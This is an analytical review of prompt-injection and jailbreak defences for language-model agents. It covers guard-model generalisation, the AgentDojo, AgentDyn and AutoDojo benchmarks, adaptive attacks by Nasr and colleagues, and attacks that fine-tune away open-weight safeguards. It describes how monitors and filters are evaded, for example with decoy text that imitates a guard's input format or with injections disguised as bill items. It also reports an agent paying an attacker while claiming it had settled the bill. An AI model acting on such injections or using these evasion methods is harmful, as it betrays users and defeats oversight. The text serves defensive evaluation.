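For more direct evidence, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any prompt. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. (The classifier was right 96.6% of the time when it used these features.) Fomin trained a detector on the features and measured how much each feature's weight depended on any one dataset:

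rⱼ = minimum over datasets i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j when the detector trains on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is missing. Fomin calls rⱼ the feature's retention. In an invented example with three datasets, two features might have these weights:

| Feature | All data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90 |
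| 2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 / 0.80 = 0.15 |

Feature 2 has the larger weight in the full detector, but nearly all the evidence that this feature indicates an attack came from dataset C. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). The Llama figure rises from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

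Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were noticeably more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones. A detector builder who checked only for that difference would have mistaken them for signs of an attack.

A feature can have low retention without being spurious. If dataset C is the only one with password attacks, a feature that correctly recognises them will lose its weight when C is left out. The withheld scores have the same problem. A detector trained without Mosscap loses its main source of password attacks as well as Mosscap's formatting, so the 20-point drop in accuracy doesn't measure shortcuts alone. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points because other features compensated, so Fomin doesn't claim that those shortcuts cause the gap.

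Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, the last of them on Gemma and the others on Llama:

| Remedy | Change in performance on withheld datasets |
|---|---|
| Train the detector so that a second classifier can't identify the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions in the internal values that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give samples from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, more mildly | −0.5 |
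| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign samples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Switch off the shortcut features | +0.7 |

None of them came close to recovering the loss, although Fomin didn't search exhaustively for the best settings. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy on LLMail-Inject by 21 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so deleting one damages the other.

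Fomin also found that 10.5% of samples had an exact duplicate in another dataset, and that all of these were harmless prompts. Withholding a dataset doesn't remove copies of its prompts from the others, so the detector had already seen some of the harmless prompts it was tested on. Removing the duplicates would probably widen the gap slightly, as Fomin also expects.

### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

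Someone who downloads a finished guard model usually can't retrain it without one dataset, and may not know what its developer trained it on. The alternative is to write new prompts. Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, did this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, which tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 145 of them new. These are the results for five of the models:

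| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Young suggests that public prompts may have leaked into the models' training data, but accepts that the results can't prove it. There are several other possible explanations.

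About 38% of the prompts in the public set are harmless, compared with only 7% in the new one. A model that lets nearly everything through will therefore score much lower on the new set, even if it is equally good at spotting harmful prompts in both. This explains most of LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap. Calculated from Young's totals, its catch rate was about 21% for the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% for the harmful new ones. Qwen3Guard, however, did much worse at spotting harmful prompts in the new set, catching at most 36% of them compared with about 90% in the public set.

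Sample size can't explain the result for Qwen3Guard either. Young puts the margin of error for the new set at about 8 points. The true margin may be wider, because prompts written by one team may resemble one another, but it would have to be several times wider to account for a 57-point drop. The size of the set matters more for comparisons by category, since most categories have only ten prompts each.

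The professional framing of many new prompts is harder to rule out as the cause. All ten models did badly on the 28 prompts that present the request as ordinary business, and the best caught only a quarter. A detector could fail on this style because it had never trained on it, even if it had memorised no public prompts. Young also concedes that researchers who write their own test may favour attacks they expect to work. Some of the new prompts may not deserve blocking; one example in the paper is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering.

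The comparison between models gives some support to Young's suggestion. Qwen3Guard was 6 points ahead of Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B on the public prompts and 13 points behind it on the new ones. If the new prompts were only harder, Qwen3Guard would probably have stayed ahead. But it may have trained on many prompts similar in style to the public ones without seeing the test prompts themselves, which would produce the same reversal.

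Young also found that Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1 point across seven versions of its instructions, and interpreted this as a sign that the model had learned general concepts of harm. However, 90% of the prompts in that experiment were public, and a model could recognise a memorised prompt whatever the instructions.

A better experiment would vary novelty and framing separately. Researchers could write new prompts in the blunt style of the public ones and rewrite the public requests in a professional style. If Qwen3Guard caught the new blunt prompts but missed the rewritten public ones, framing would be the likely cause. If it missed the new blunt prompts while models of similar quality caught them, contamination would become much more plausible.

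Young recommends ranking guard models mainly by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B ranks best on that measure, with a loss of 6.5 points, but a detector that guessed at random would lose nothing. Because only ten of the new prompts are harmless, a detector that flagged every prompt would get 93% of the new set right, better than any of the ten models. A buyer needs to know the detection rate and the false positive rate on new prompts, and ten harmless prompts are too few to measure the false positive rate.

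### When an attack family is really unseen

New prompts and withheld datasets can still closely resemble the training data. In *Rapid Response*, a study of how quickly developers can block a jailbreak after seeing it, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested close variants separately from more distant ones. They took one example of each of several jailbreak strategies, had a language model write many similar prompts, and trained a classifier on the results. The classifier cut the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and that of less similar variants by a factor of more than 15.

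Fomin also ran a stricter test that withheld whole categories of attack from training. Detection of plainly harmful requests fell from 71.1% when one dataset of them was withheld to 44.6% when both were. The two datasets are very similar, so in the first test the detector had still trained on data much like the data it was tested on. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, withholding the whole category instead of one dataset lowered detection by only about one percentage point.

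A withheld attack family can also be easy to detect because it shares a trait with the families used in training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reports the result mentioned at the start, in which a detector called AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks from families it hadn't trained on. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier one in the same session, then looks for unusually large groups of similar queries. A small neural network judges the pattern of links within each group. The four attack families search for a system prompt in different ways, but all can produce many related queries, so a detector that has learned to recognise such groups from three families can recognise them in the fourth.

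This is useful if real attackers behave the same way, but it is weak evidence about an attacker who succeeds with one question or whose questions have little in common. The researchers withheld only the attacks, and drew the harmless test prompts from the same pool as the harmless training prompts. The test also used ready-made groups of queries, half malicious and half harmless. When the researchers mixed attacks into a stream of ordinary queries at a ratio of one to nine, the detection rate was as low as 91.1% in some tests and the false positive rate as high as 3.4%.

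Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, withheld much more from training. The attack adds text that imitates the guard model's own input format, so that the guard judges a harmless passage, the decoy, instead of the harmful request. A grammar generates many versions of the attack by varying features such as the format, the language and the number of imitations. Kanwat kept whole branches of this grammar out of training, along with half of the decoys and half of the imitation questions that introduce them.

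These are the shares of attacks that got past Mistral AI's guard model Shieldstral, counting only requests that it flags when nobody disguises them:

| Defence | Families used in training | Withheld families | Withheld families, decoys and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 85.1% | 75.0% |
| List of known patterns | 0.0% | 24.5% | 23.2% |
| Further training (two runs) | 1.0–1.8% | 1.2–2.0% | 0.8–1.6% |

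The pattern list looks slightly better than the trained guard on the families used in training, but worse on the withheld families. Every attack that got past the list came from one of two families with non-English labels, so a longer list would have stopped them too. The list also flagged more than half of a set of harmless texts with a similar layout, such as forms and chat logs, while the trained guard flagged 5%. Shieldstral misses about half of all harmful requests even without an attack, and the training didn't change that.

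Kanwat assigned each prompt to training or testing by a number computed from its text, so identical prompts always end up in the same set, though reworded copies may not. In a first round of experiments, however, 380 of the 500 harmless test texts had been available for training. One defence from that round flagged none of the 500, but because of the overlap, this is little evidence of how it would treat new texts. Kanwat reports the overlap and also reports adding the test with withheld decoys after seeing the first results.

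The training and test attacks still had two things in common. The added text was in the same place relative to the request in nearly all the training attacks and all the sampled test attacks. The training decoys and the withheld decoys were also two halves of the same pool. An automated search with access to the guard's score, and able to change both the text's position and the source of the decoy, got past the trained guard on 47 of 50 requests. It moved the added text in 34 of those cases and took the decoy from a separate collection of ordinary user prompts in all 47. Kanwat's experiment can't show which change mattered more.

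## AgentDojo, a benchmark that many agent defences were built on

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a benchmark that runs a whole agent in a simulated office or bank and checks what the agent did, such as whether it sent money to an attacker. A detector's score doesn't show whether an agent that uses the detector would still do that. The benchmark has become the most widely used test of defences against prompt injection. Its tasks and ready-made attacks are public, so builders can study them while they develop a defence.

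### One test case from request to score

AgentDojo has four task suites: workspace (email, calendar and file storage), banking, travel, and Slack (team chat). The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. Some later papers count 949 cases, probably because the benchmark has since added workspace attacks, written by NIST, that attempt mass data theft. Two papers that report AgentDojo results may therefore have used different tests.

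AgentDojo inserts the attacker's text at placeholders in the data that the agent's tools return. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), these placeholders are where untrusted text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email. AgentDojo also tests whether the agent can carry out each of the attacker's goals when a user requests it directly. If it can't, a failed attack is not evidence that the defence worked.

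A banking case from *AutoDojo* works like this:

1. The user asks the agent to pay a bill and names the file that contains it. The attacker wants the agent to send money to a different account.
2. The agent opens the file with a tool, which returns the bill with the attacker's text inside it.
3. The agent decides what to do next and may call the tool that sends money.
4. When the agent has finished, a program inspects the simulated bank. If the attacker's payment has gone through, the attack counts as a success. A separate check determines whether the agent completed the user's task.

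Across many cases, these checks give the attack success rate and utility under attack, which is the share of user tasks the agent completes despite the injections. The third measure is benign utility.

The best-known stock attack, "important instructions", presents the attacker's goal as a message from the user that the agent must deal with first. AgentDojo's developers called their attacks "relatively simple" and described the benchmark as an environment to which others could add tasks, defences and adaptive attacks, "not a static test suite". Most papers on defences have nevertheless reused the stock attacks, according to *AutoDojo*.

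### A simple filter with a perfect score

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, showed how little it takes to defeat the stock attacks. Their "sanitiser" is a language model that sits between the agent and its tools. It receives the user's request and each tool's output, and rewrites the output without any instructions that are unrelated to the request. These are results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo under the "important instructions" attack:

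| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool output | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Public injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Tool filter (allows only tools that seem relevant) | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| CaMeL (figures from its builders) | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Sanitiser | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

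The sanitiser stopped every attack but lowered benign utility by 9 points, or by 15 points according to an appendix table that puts utility at 67.7%. CaMeL is far more elaborate. One language model writes a program from the user's request alone, a second reads untrusted data but cannot call tools, and fixed policies check every tool call.

The sanitiser also reduced the attack success rate on three other benchmarks, from 56.1% to 0.0% on τ-bench, from 8.3% to 0.3% on InjecAgent, and from 68.8% to 16.3% on Agent Security Bench. The 16.3% contradicts the abstract's claim of perfect security on all four benchmarks, although Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remaining successful attacks to that benchmark's scoring.

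The researchers used the same prompt for every model and benchmark, so they didn't tune the sanitiser to each test. They also tried sanitisers built on models whose training data ended before AgentDojo came out, and the attack success rate stayed close to zero, which makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the benchmark. But the researchers could read the stock attacks before they wrote the prompt, and those attacks are easy to recognise because they use fixed tags and contain explicit commands. Since a short prompt can reach 0% on these attacks, that score is weak evidence that a defence would stop harder ones.

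Bhagwatkar and colleagues object to how the builders of a rival filter, PromptArmor, tested it. PromptArmor uses a language model to find and delete injections, and its builders reported an attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo. But they used different system messages for different benchmarks, which lets builders fit a defence to each test's data and attacks. A company that installs the filter can't do the same for emails it hasn't received yet. Bhagwatkar and colleagues don't measure how much PromptArmor gained from this.

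### Faults in the tests

In the bill-payment case, the injection replaces the items and amounts on the bill, so the agent can't pay it correctly even if it ignores the attacker. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found this fault in several AgentDojo tasks. Some of the checks on user tasks are also too strict. In one Slack task, the agent must send a colleague a summary, and the check requires exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an agent that also sends a second message gets no credit.

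Correcting these faults raised undefended GPT-4o's utility under another stock attack from 60.9% to 72.2%, while the attack success rate stayed at about 34%. The faults had made the undefended agent look less useful than it was, and so made any defence look better by comparison. On the corrected benchmark, the sanitiser's utility under attack was 72.6%, almost the same as with no defence. Some of its 19-point advantage in the table above may come from the faults, though the attack used there was also more successful.

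Agent Security Bench inflated attack success rates by adding the attacker's tools to the agent's toolset even when the agent hadn't chosen them, and counting any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate without a defence fell from about 70% to 9.3%. Most of the attacks that a defence appeared to stop on the original version could therefore succeed only because the benchmark had added the attacker's tools. The benchmark's utility score was unreliable too, because an agent could get full marks by calling every available tool, as one Llama model did.

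InjecAgent doesn't measure utility, so its results don't show how much a defence reduces an agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. The public detector in the table above reduced the success rate of one set of InjecAgent attacks to 0.0%. On τ-bench, which does measure utility, it also stopped every attack, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 51.7% to 6.9%.

### Three stages of attack

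Bhagwatkar and colleagues then attacked their own sanitiser and PromptArmor on the Slack suite. They moved to the next stage only for cases in which the previous one had failed:

| Stage | Additional successes against PromptArmor | Additional successes against the sanitiser |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stock attack | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| 2. Seven templates that disguise the injection as trustworthy data | 64.0% | 12.5% |
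| 3. Up to ten rewrites by a model that knows the defence and gets feedback | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Total | 75.5% | 30.0% |

The second stage needed no feedback from the defence, yet it bypassed PromptArmor in most cases. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the sanitiser did better because it rewrites the whole tool output, while PromptArmor must first identify the injected passage. They designed both the sanitiser and the attack, so an independent attacker might find different weaknesses.

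A 30% attack success rate is a poor result for a defence that had previously held the rate to 0%. That figure may overstate the average risk across AgentDojo, because Slack is the easiest suite to attack. With no defence, the stock attack from the first stage succeeded about 61% of the time on Slack and 12% on workspace.

### AgentDyn: the same attack in new scenarios

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, kept the "important instructions" attack and wrote new scenarios for it. They argue that AgentDojo rewards two shortcuts. Only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds along the way, so a defence can hold the agent to its initial plan and make it fail few tasks. The documents the agent reads also contain few helpful instructions, so a defence can delete every instruction it finds. In real work, a checkout page may tell the agent to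 log in first, and the agent may then need to fetch a passcode from an email.

AgentDyn has 60 user tasks and 560 security cases in three suites, which cover shopping, GitHub and daily life. Every task requires the agent to revise its plan and contains at least one helpful instruction. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and involve more tools and applications. Li and colleagues put injections only where an outsider could plausibly place them, such as in a web page's advertising banner rather than in the owner's text.

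These are the results on GPT-4o, except for MetaSecAlign, which is a model in its own right:

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting (marks tool outputs with delimiters) | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 (detector) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
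| ProtectAI (detector) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent (restricts tool calls) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT (restricts tool calls) | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

Repeating the request, spotlighting and PromptGuard 2 all failed on security because more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. PromptGuard 2 also lost most of its utility under attack because, when it detects an injection, it discards the tool's whole output, including the parts the agent needs.

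ProtectAI, PIGuard, the tool filter, CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT failed on utility. ProtectAI and PIGuard treated helpful instructions as attacks. The tool filter removed tools that seemed irrelevant at the start but were needed later. Progent was unreliable at determining what to allow when there were many tools, and its mistakes accumulated over long tasks until it blocked almost everything useful.

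MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in data, is the only defence in the table with low attack success and nearly normal utility. But the stock attack succeeded against it 9.0% of the time, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo. The attack was of the same type, so the model's robustness depended partly on the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search had already defeated the same model 96% of the time.

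The results for CaMeL need more caution. It turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything, so it was bound to do badly on AgentDyn, where all 60 tasks require a change of plan. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own tests on these suites because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each suite. Ordinary office work probably requires replanning more often than AgentDojo, where 6 of the 97 tasks require it, but less often than AgentDyn. A company that wants to know how much CaMeL would limit its agent should therefore test the defence on its own tasks.

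Each benign utility figure comes from 60 tasks, so small differences mean little. Repeating the request scored 10 points higher than no defence, a difference of six tasks. Some of the researchers had also built PIGuard and DRIFT, but those two lost a lot of utility as well.

AgentDyn still doesn't test whether a defence can handle new attacks. Li and colleagues based their main analysis on older models such as GPT-4o because developers have probably trained newer ones on the stock attack.

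### AutoDojo: attacks that improve through trial and error

*AutoDojo* replaces AgentDojo's stock attacks with injections that a language model improves for each defended agent. It tested ten defences and five target models on the banking, Slack and travel suites. It left out the workspace suite because, in more than half of that suite's cases, the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's.

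The attacker can't see the defence, the agent's replies or the user's request. It learns only how often an injection succeeds. An injection x gets the score

S(x) = number of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal after reading x

where each case is a different user request that leads the agent to the same document. An attacker who plants text on a web page doesn't know what the next user will ask for, so the injection has to work for many requests. The optimising model sees the best attempts so far with their scores, works out why some did better, and writes a new one. It does this six times for each goal. These are some of the results on GPT-4o-mini:

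| Defence | Benign utility | Stock attack succeeds | AutoDojo succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

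In the top two rows, the stock attack did better than AutoDojo. AutoDojo's final injections all had to be newly written, even if one of the existing attacks that its search started from was more successful. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two figures is a better guide to the risk.

The bill-payment case shows how PIGuard went from 0% to 28.0%. PIGuard scores each sentence of a tool's output and deletes those that look like injections. It deleted most of the stock attack, which left the agent with nothing to pay. AutoDojo's version looked like an ordinary part of the bill and contained no obvious command, so PIGuard let it through. The agent paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill.

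PIGuard did much better on the other four models, where AutoDojo succeeded between 0.8% and 10.5% of the time. All these figures come from single runs, so small differences may be due to chance, but the 28.0% rate doesn't depend much on the details of the search. Two other optimising models reached 24.9% and 26.2%, and doubling the rounds to twelve raised the rate only to 30.8%.

Giving the optimiser the reason each attempt had failed, along with PIGuard's internal scores, lowered the rate to 23.4%. The optimiser concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote injections that influenced the agent less. An attacker with more information can therefore do worse if the search uses that information badly, and a low rate against such an attacker may be little evidence that the defence is strong.

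### How much the user leaves open

AutoDojo's bill worked partly because the user had left the amount and the recipient to the file. The researchers sorted the user tasks by how much they leave to outside content:

- A fully specified request states the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one the user gives.
- A request with open details states the action but leaves something to be read elsewhere, as when the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file.
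- A request with an open action leaves even the action to outside content, such as asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of fully specified cases, 31.1% of those with open details and 54.2% of those with an open action. Attacks are harder to detect with a filter that looks for commands when the user has told the agent to take its instructions from the document. The overall rate of 28.0% reflects AgentDojo's mix of requests, in which only 24 of the 389 cases have an open action. An assistant that mainly works through to-do lists could be at much greater risk than this average suggests.

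However, the evidence for the size of the effect is thin. The 24 cases come from four user requests, one in banking and three in Slack, while most of the fully specified cases come from travel, so some of the difference may come from the suites rather than the kind of request. Banking, the only suite with all three kinds of request, shows the same order, but it has just one request with an open action. On AgentDyn, fully specified requests were also safer in the GitHub and shopping suites, but the daily life suite showed no such pattern.

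### Limits enforced outside the model

Progent, ROPE and CaMeL limit what the agent may do, whatever it has read, so they don't depend on recognising an injection. In Progent, a language model derives a policy from the user's request and can update it as the agent works, but a separate rule-based check decides whether each tool call is allowed. ROPE checks where a value such as an account number came from, which rewording an injection doesn't change, and blocks sensitive tool calls if the value came from untrusted content and not from the user.

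AutoDojo's success rate against Progent never exceeded 7.7% on any of the five models. It was slightly higher than the stock attack's on three and slightly lower on two. This is good evidence that when a defence keeps the success rate of stock attacks low, it can do the same against an adaptive attacker. However, to save money, the researchers developed the attacks against a version of Progent whose policies came from a cheaper model, then measured success against the standard version. An attacker who practised on the standard version might do better.

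Progent's utility held up less well. On AgentDojo, it lowered benign utility by 3.5 to 10.6 points, depending on the model. When the same researchers ran it on AgentDyn's scenarios, utility fell from 46.7% to 6.7% on GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A builder who had tested only on AgentDojo would not have seen these larger losses.

ROPE has the best combination of utility and security on AgentDyn. On GPT-4o-mini, it had 43.3% benign utility and let through 2.9% of AutoDojo's attacks. But several of the researchers behind *AutoDojo* also built ROPE, and AgentDyn was already public when ROPE came out, so outsiders should repeat the test on scenarios that ROPE's builders haven't seen.

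A smaller test also found that Progent withstood an adaptive attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* ran it with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on part of AgentDojo. The attack presented the malicious action as a routine step that already had approval, in the hope that Progent's policy model would allow it. These are the average attack success rates over three runs:

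| Suite | No defence, stock attack | Progent, stock attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The workspace results are not evidence for or against Progent, because the attacks failed there even without a defence. The adaptive attack may also have been weak. Making the injection sound routine probably made the agent less likely to act on it, which would explain why the adaptive attack did worse than the stock attack on Slack. The three runs gave similar results, but all used the same eight user tasks per suite, so they don't measure how much results would vary with other tasks.

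The test comes from LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools of this kind, and it is preliminary and has not been peer reviewed. LaunchSafe does report that average utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% and that the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers next plan to test an attack that uses only actions the policy already allows. A bill payment would suit such an attack, because the policy has to let the agent send money and the agent gets the account number from the file.

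## Published language-model defences retested by outsiders

Most published results for language-model defences come from the people who built them. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published attacks on 12 defences, most of which other people had built. The builders had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

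### Twelve defences and a common method of attack

The 12 defences work in four ways:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching is another name for repeating the user's request, and RPO adds a passage that an optimiser chose for its success against earlier jailbreaks.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- ProtectAI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters.
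- Data Sentinel and MELON use a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

Nasr and colleagues attacked all the defences with the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, runs them against the defended system, scores the results, keeps the most promising and uses them to produce better ones. The texts can come from a gradient calculation, a language model or a person.

Most of the attacks came from two automated versions of the loop. In the reinforcement-learning version, an attacking model had five tries per session and saw the system's reply and a score after each one. It went through 32 sessions per case, and further training pushed it towards whatever had scored well. It could also read the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence. In the search version, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts and a second model rated their progress from 1 to 10.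 The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per case and see any filter's confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much computation it takes to break.

They ran the search on 80 AgentDojo cases. These are the results on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is a model in its own right:

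| Defence | Benign utility | Stock attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75.3% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73.2% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign | 73.2% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| ProtectAI | 39.2% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| PIGuard | 39.2% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
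| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 57.7% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The stock-attack figures come from Nasr and colleagues' own runs. They measured 5% for MetaSecAlign, whose builders had reported 2%. The medians exclude cases in which the search failed.

The tests differed for the other four defences. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, both on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Against StruQ, it made the model produce a chosen phrase in every case. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's, with more than 80% accuracy. Nasr and colleagues warn that figures for different defences aren't necessarily comparable. For example, Circuit Breakers' 100% and PIGuard's 71% don't show that PIGuard is the better defence, because the two tests used different attacks, tasks and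 definitions of success.

It is safer to compare a defence with the same model undefended. With no defence on GPT-5 Mini, the stock attack never worked and the search succeeded 75% of the time. Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate to 47% and PIGuard lowered it to 49%, but it was 81% with ProtectAI. The search varies a lot from run to run and Nasr and colleagues ran it once per case, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

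They left out CaMeL, the tool filter and other defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attack could not have succeeded in most of the chosen cases. The results therefore don't show that every kind of defence fails against an adaptive attacker. *AutoDojo* later had little success against Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls.

### What went wrong

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are both meant to keep the model focused on the user's task. Many successful attacks presented the malicious action as a necessary first step in that task, so emphasising the task didn't help.

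RPO and the three trained defences are closer examples of tuning, because their builders optimised a prompt or a model against a collection of existing attacks and expected the result to work against other attacks. Attacks that imitated higher-priority system instructions usually got past the trained models. Nasr and colleagues compare this with the failure of image classifiers trained on weak attacks. In their view, only adversarial training with strong attacks gives real robustness, and then only to the kinds of attack used in training. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining any of the three defences with strong attacks.

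The filters had also been trained on known attacks. Many of the injections that got through looked like ordinary office messages and contained no obvious attempt to override the user's instructions. A stricter filter might catch more of them, but it would also block more harmless text, and ProtectAI and PIGuard had already cut benign utility almost in half.

Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring any untrusted text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. The attacks that got past this check redefined the terms of the user's task instead of giving an obviously new command.

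MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON flags the tool outputs as containing an injection. Keeping this design secret helped only a little. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON works. With that information, it wrote injections that applied only when the agent was doing the user's real task, and its success rate rose to 95%.

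The attacks could also become tuned to the test. While attacking StruQ, the automated attacker earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none exploited faults in the scoring.

### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but together they beat all 40 challenges.

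The competition and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common, each combining a task, a model and a defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the participants collectively succeeded in 100%, since one person's success in a scenario was enough. But up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search had a single run of at most 800 queries. Several independent runs would probably have done better.

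Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the automated search beat the other two participants. Even this comparison is rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others. The results show that a single automated run can miss many weaknesses that a crowd will find, but not that a typical skilled attacker beats the search. They date from 2025, so they are a poor guide to newer automated attackers such as GPT-Red.

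### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and change them. Users can remove any filter around the model, and a few steps of fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can undo its training to refuse harmful requests. In 2024, two research teams published safeguards meant to withstand such fine-tuning.

RepNoise trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful questions resemble random noise. Its builders reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after an attacker had fine-tuned it on 10,000 harmful examples. TAR removes knowledge useful for making weapons and then trains the model to resist attempts to restore it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, reported testing it against 28 fine-tuning attacks and called it the first method to prove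 robust under the paper's testing.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested both defences, using the models the builders had released. They first repeated the builders' own attacks with the same code, data and settings. RepNoise's builders had switched off the random shuffling of the fine-tuning data, so their attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues switched shuffling on and ran the attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the original, undefended one.

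Outside researchers retested TAR by rerunning three of its builders' attacks with five random seeds each. A seed determines the random choices in a run, such as the order of the data. The test was a set of multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, on which guessing scores about 25%. The builders had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. With its most successful seed, each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the original model's accuracy.

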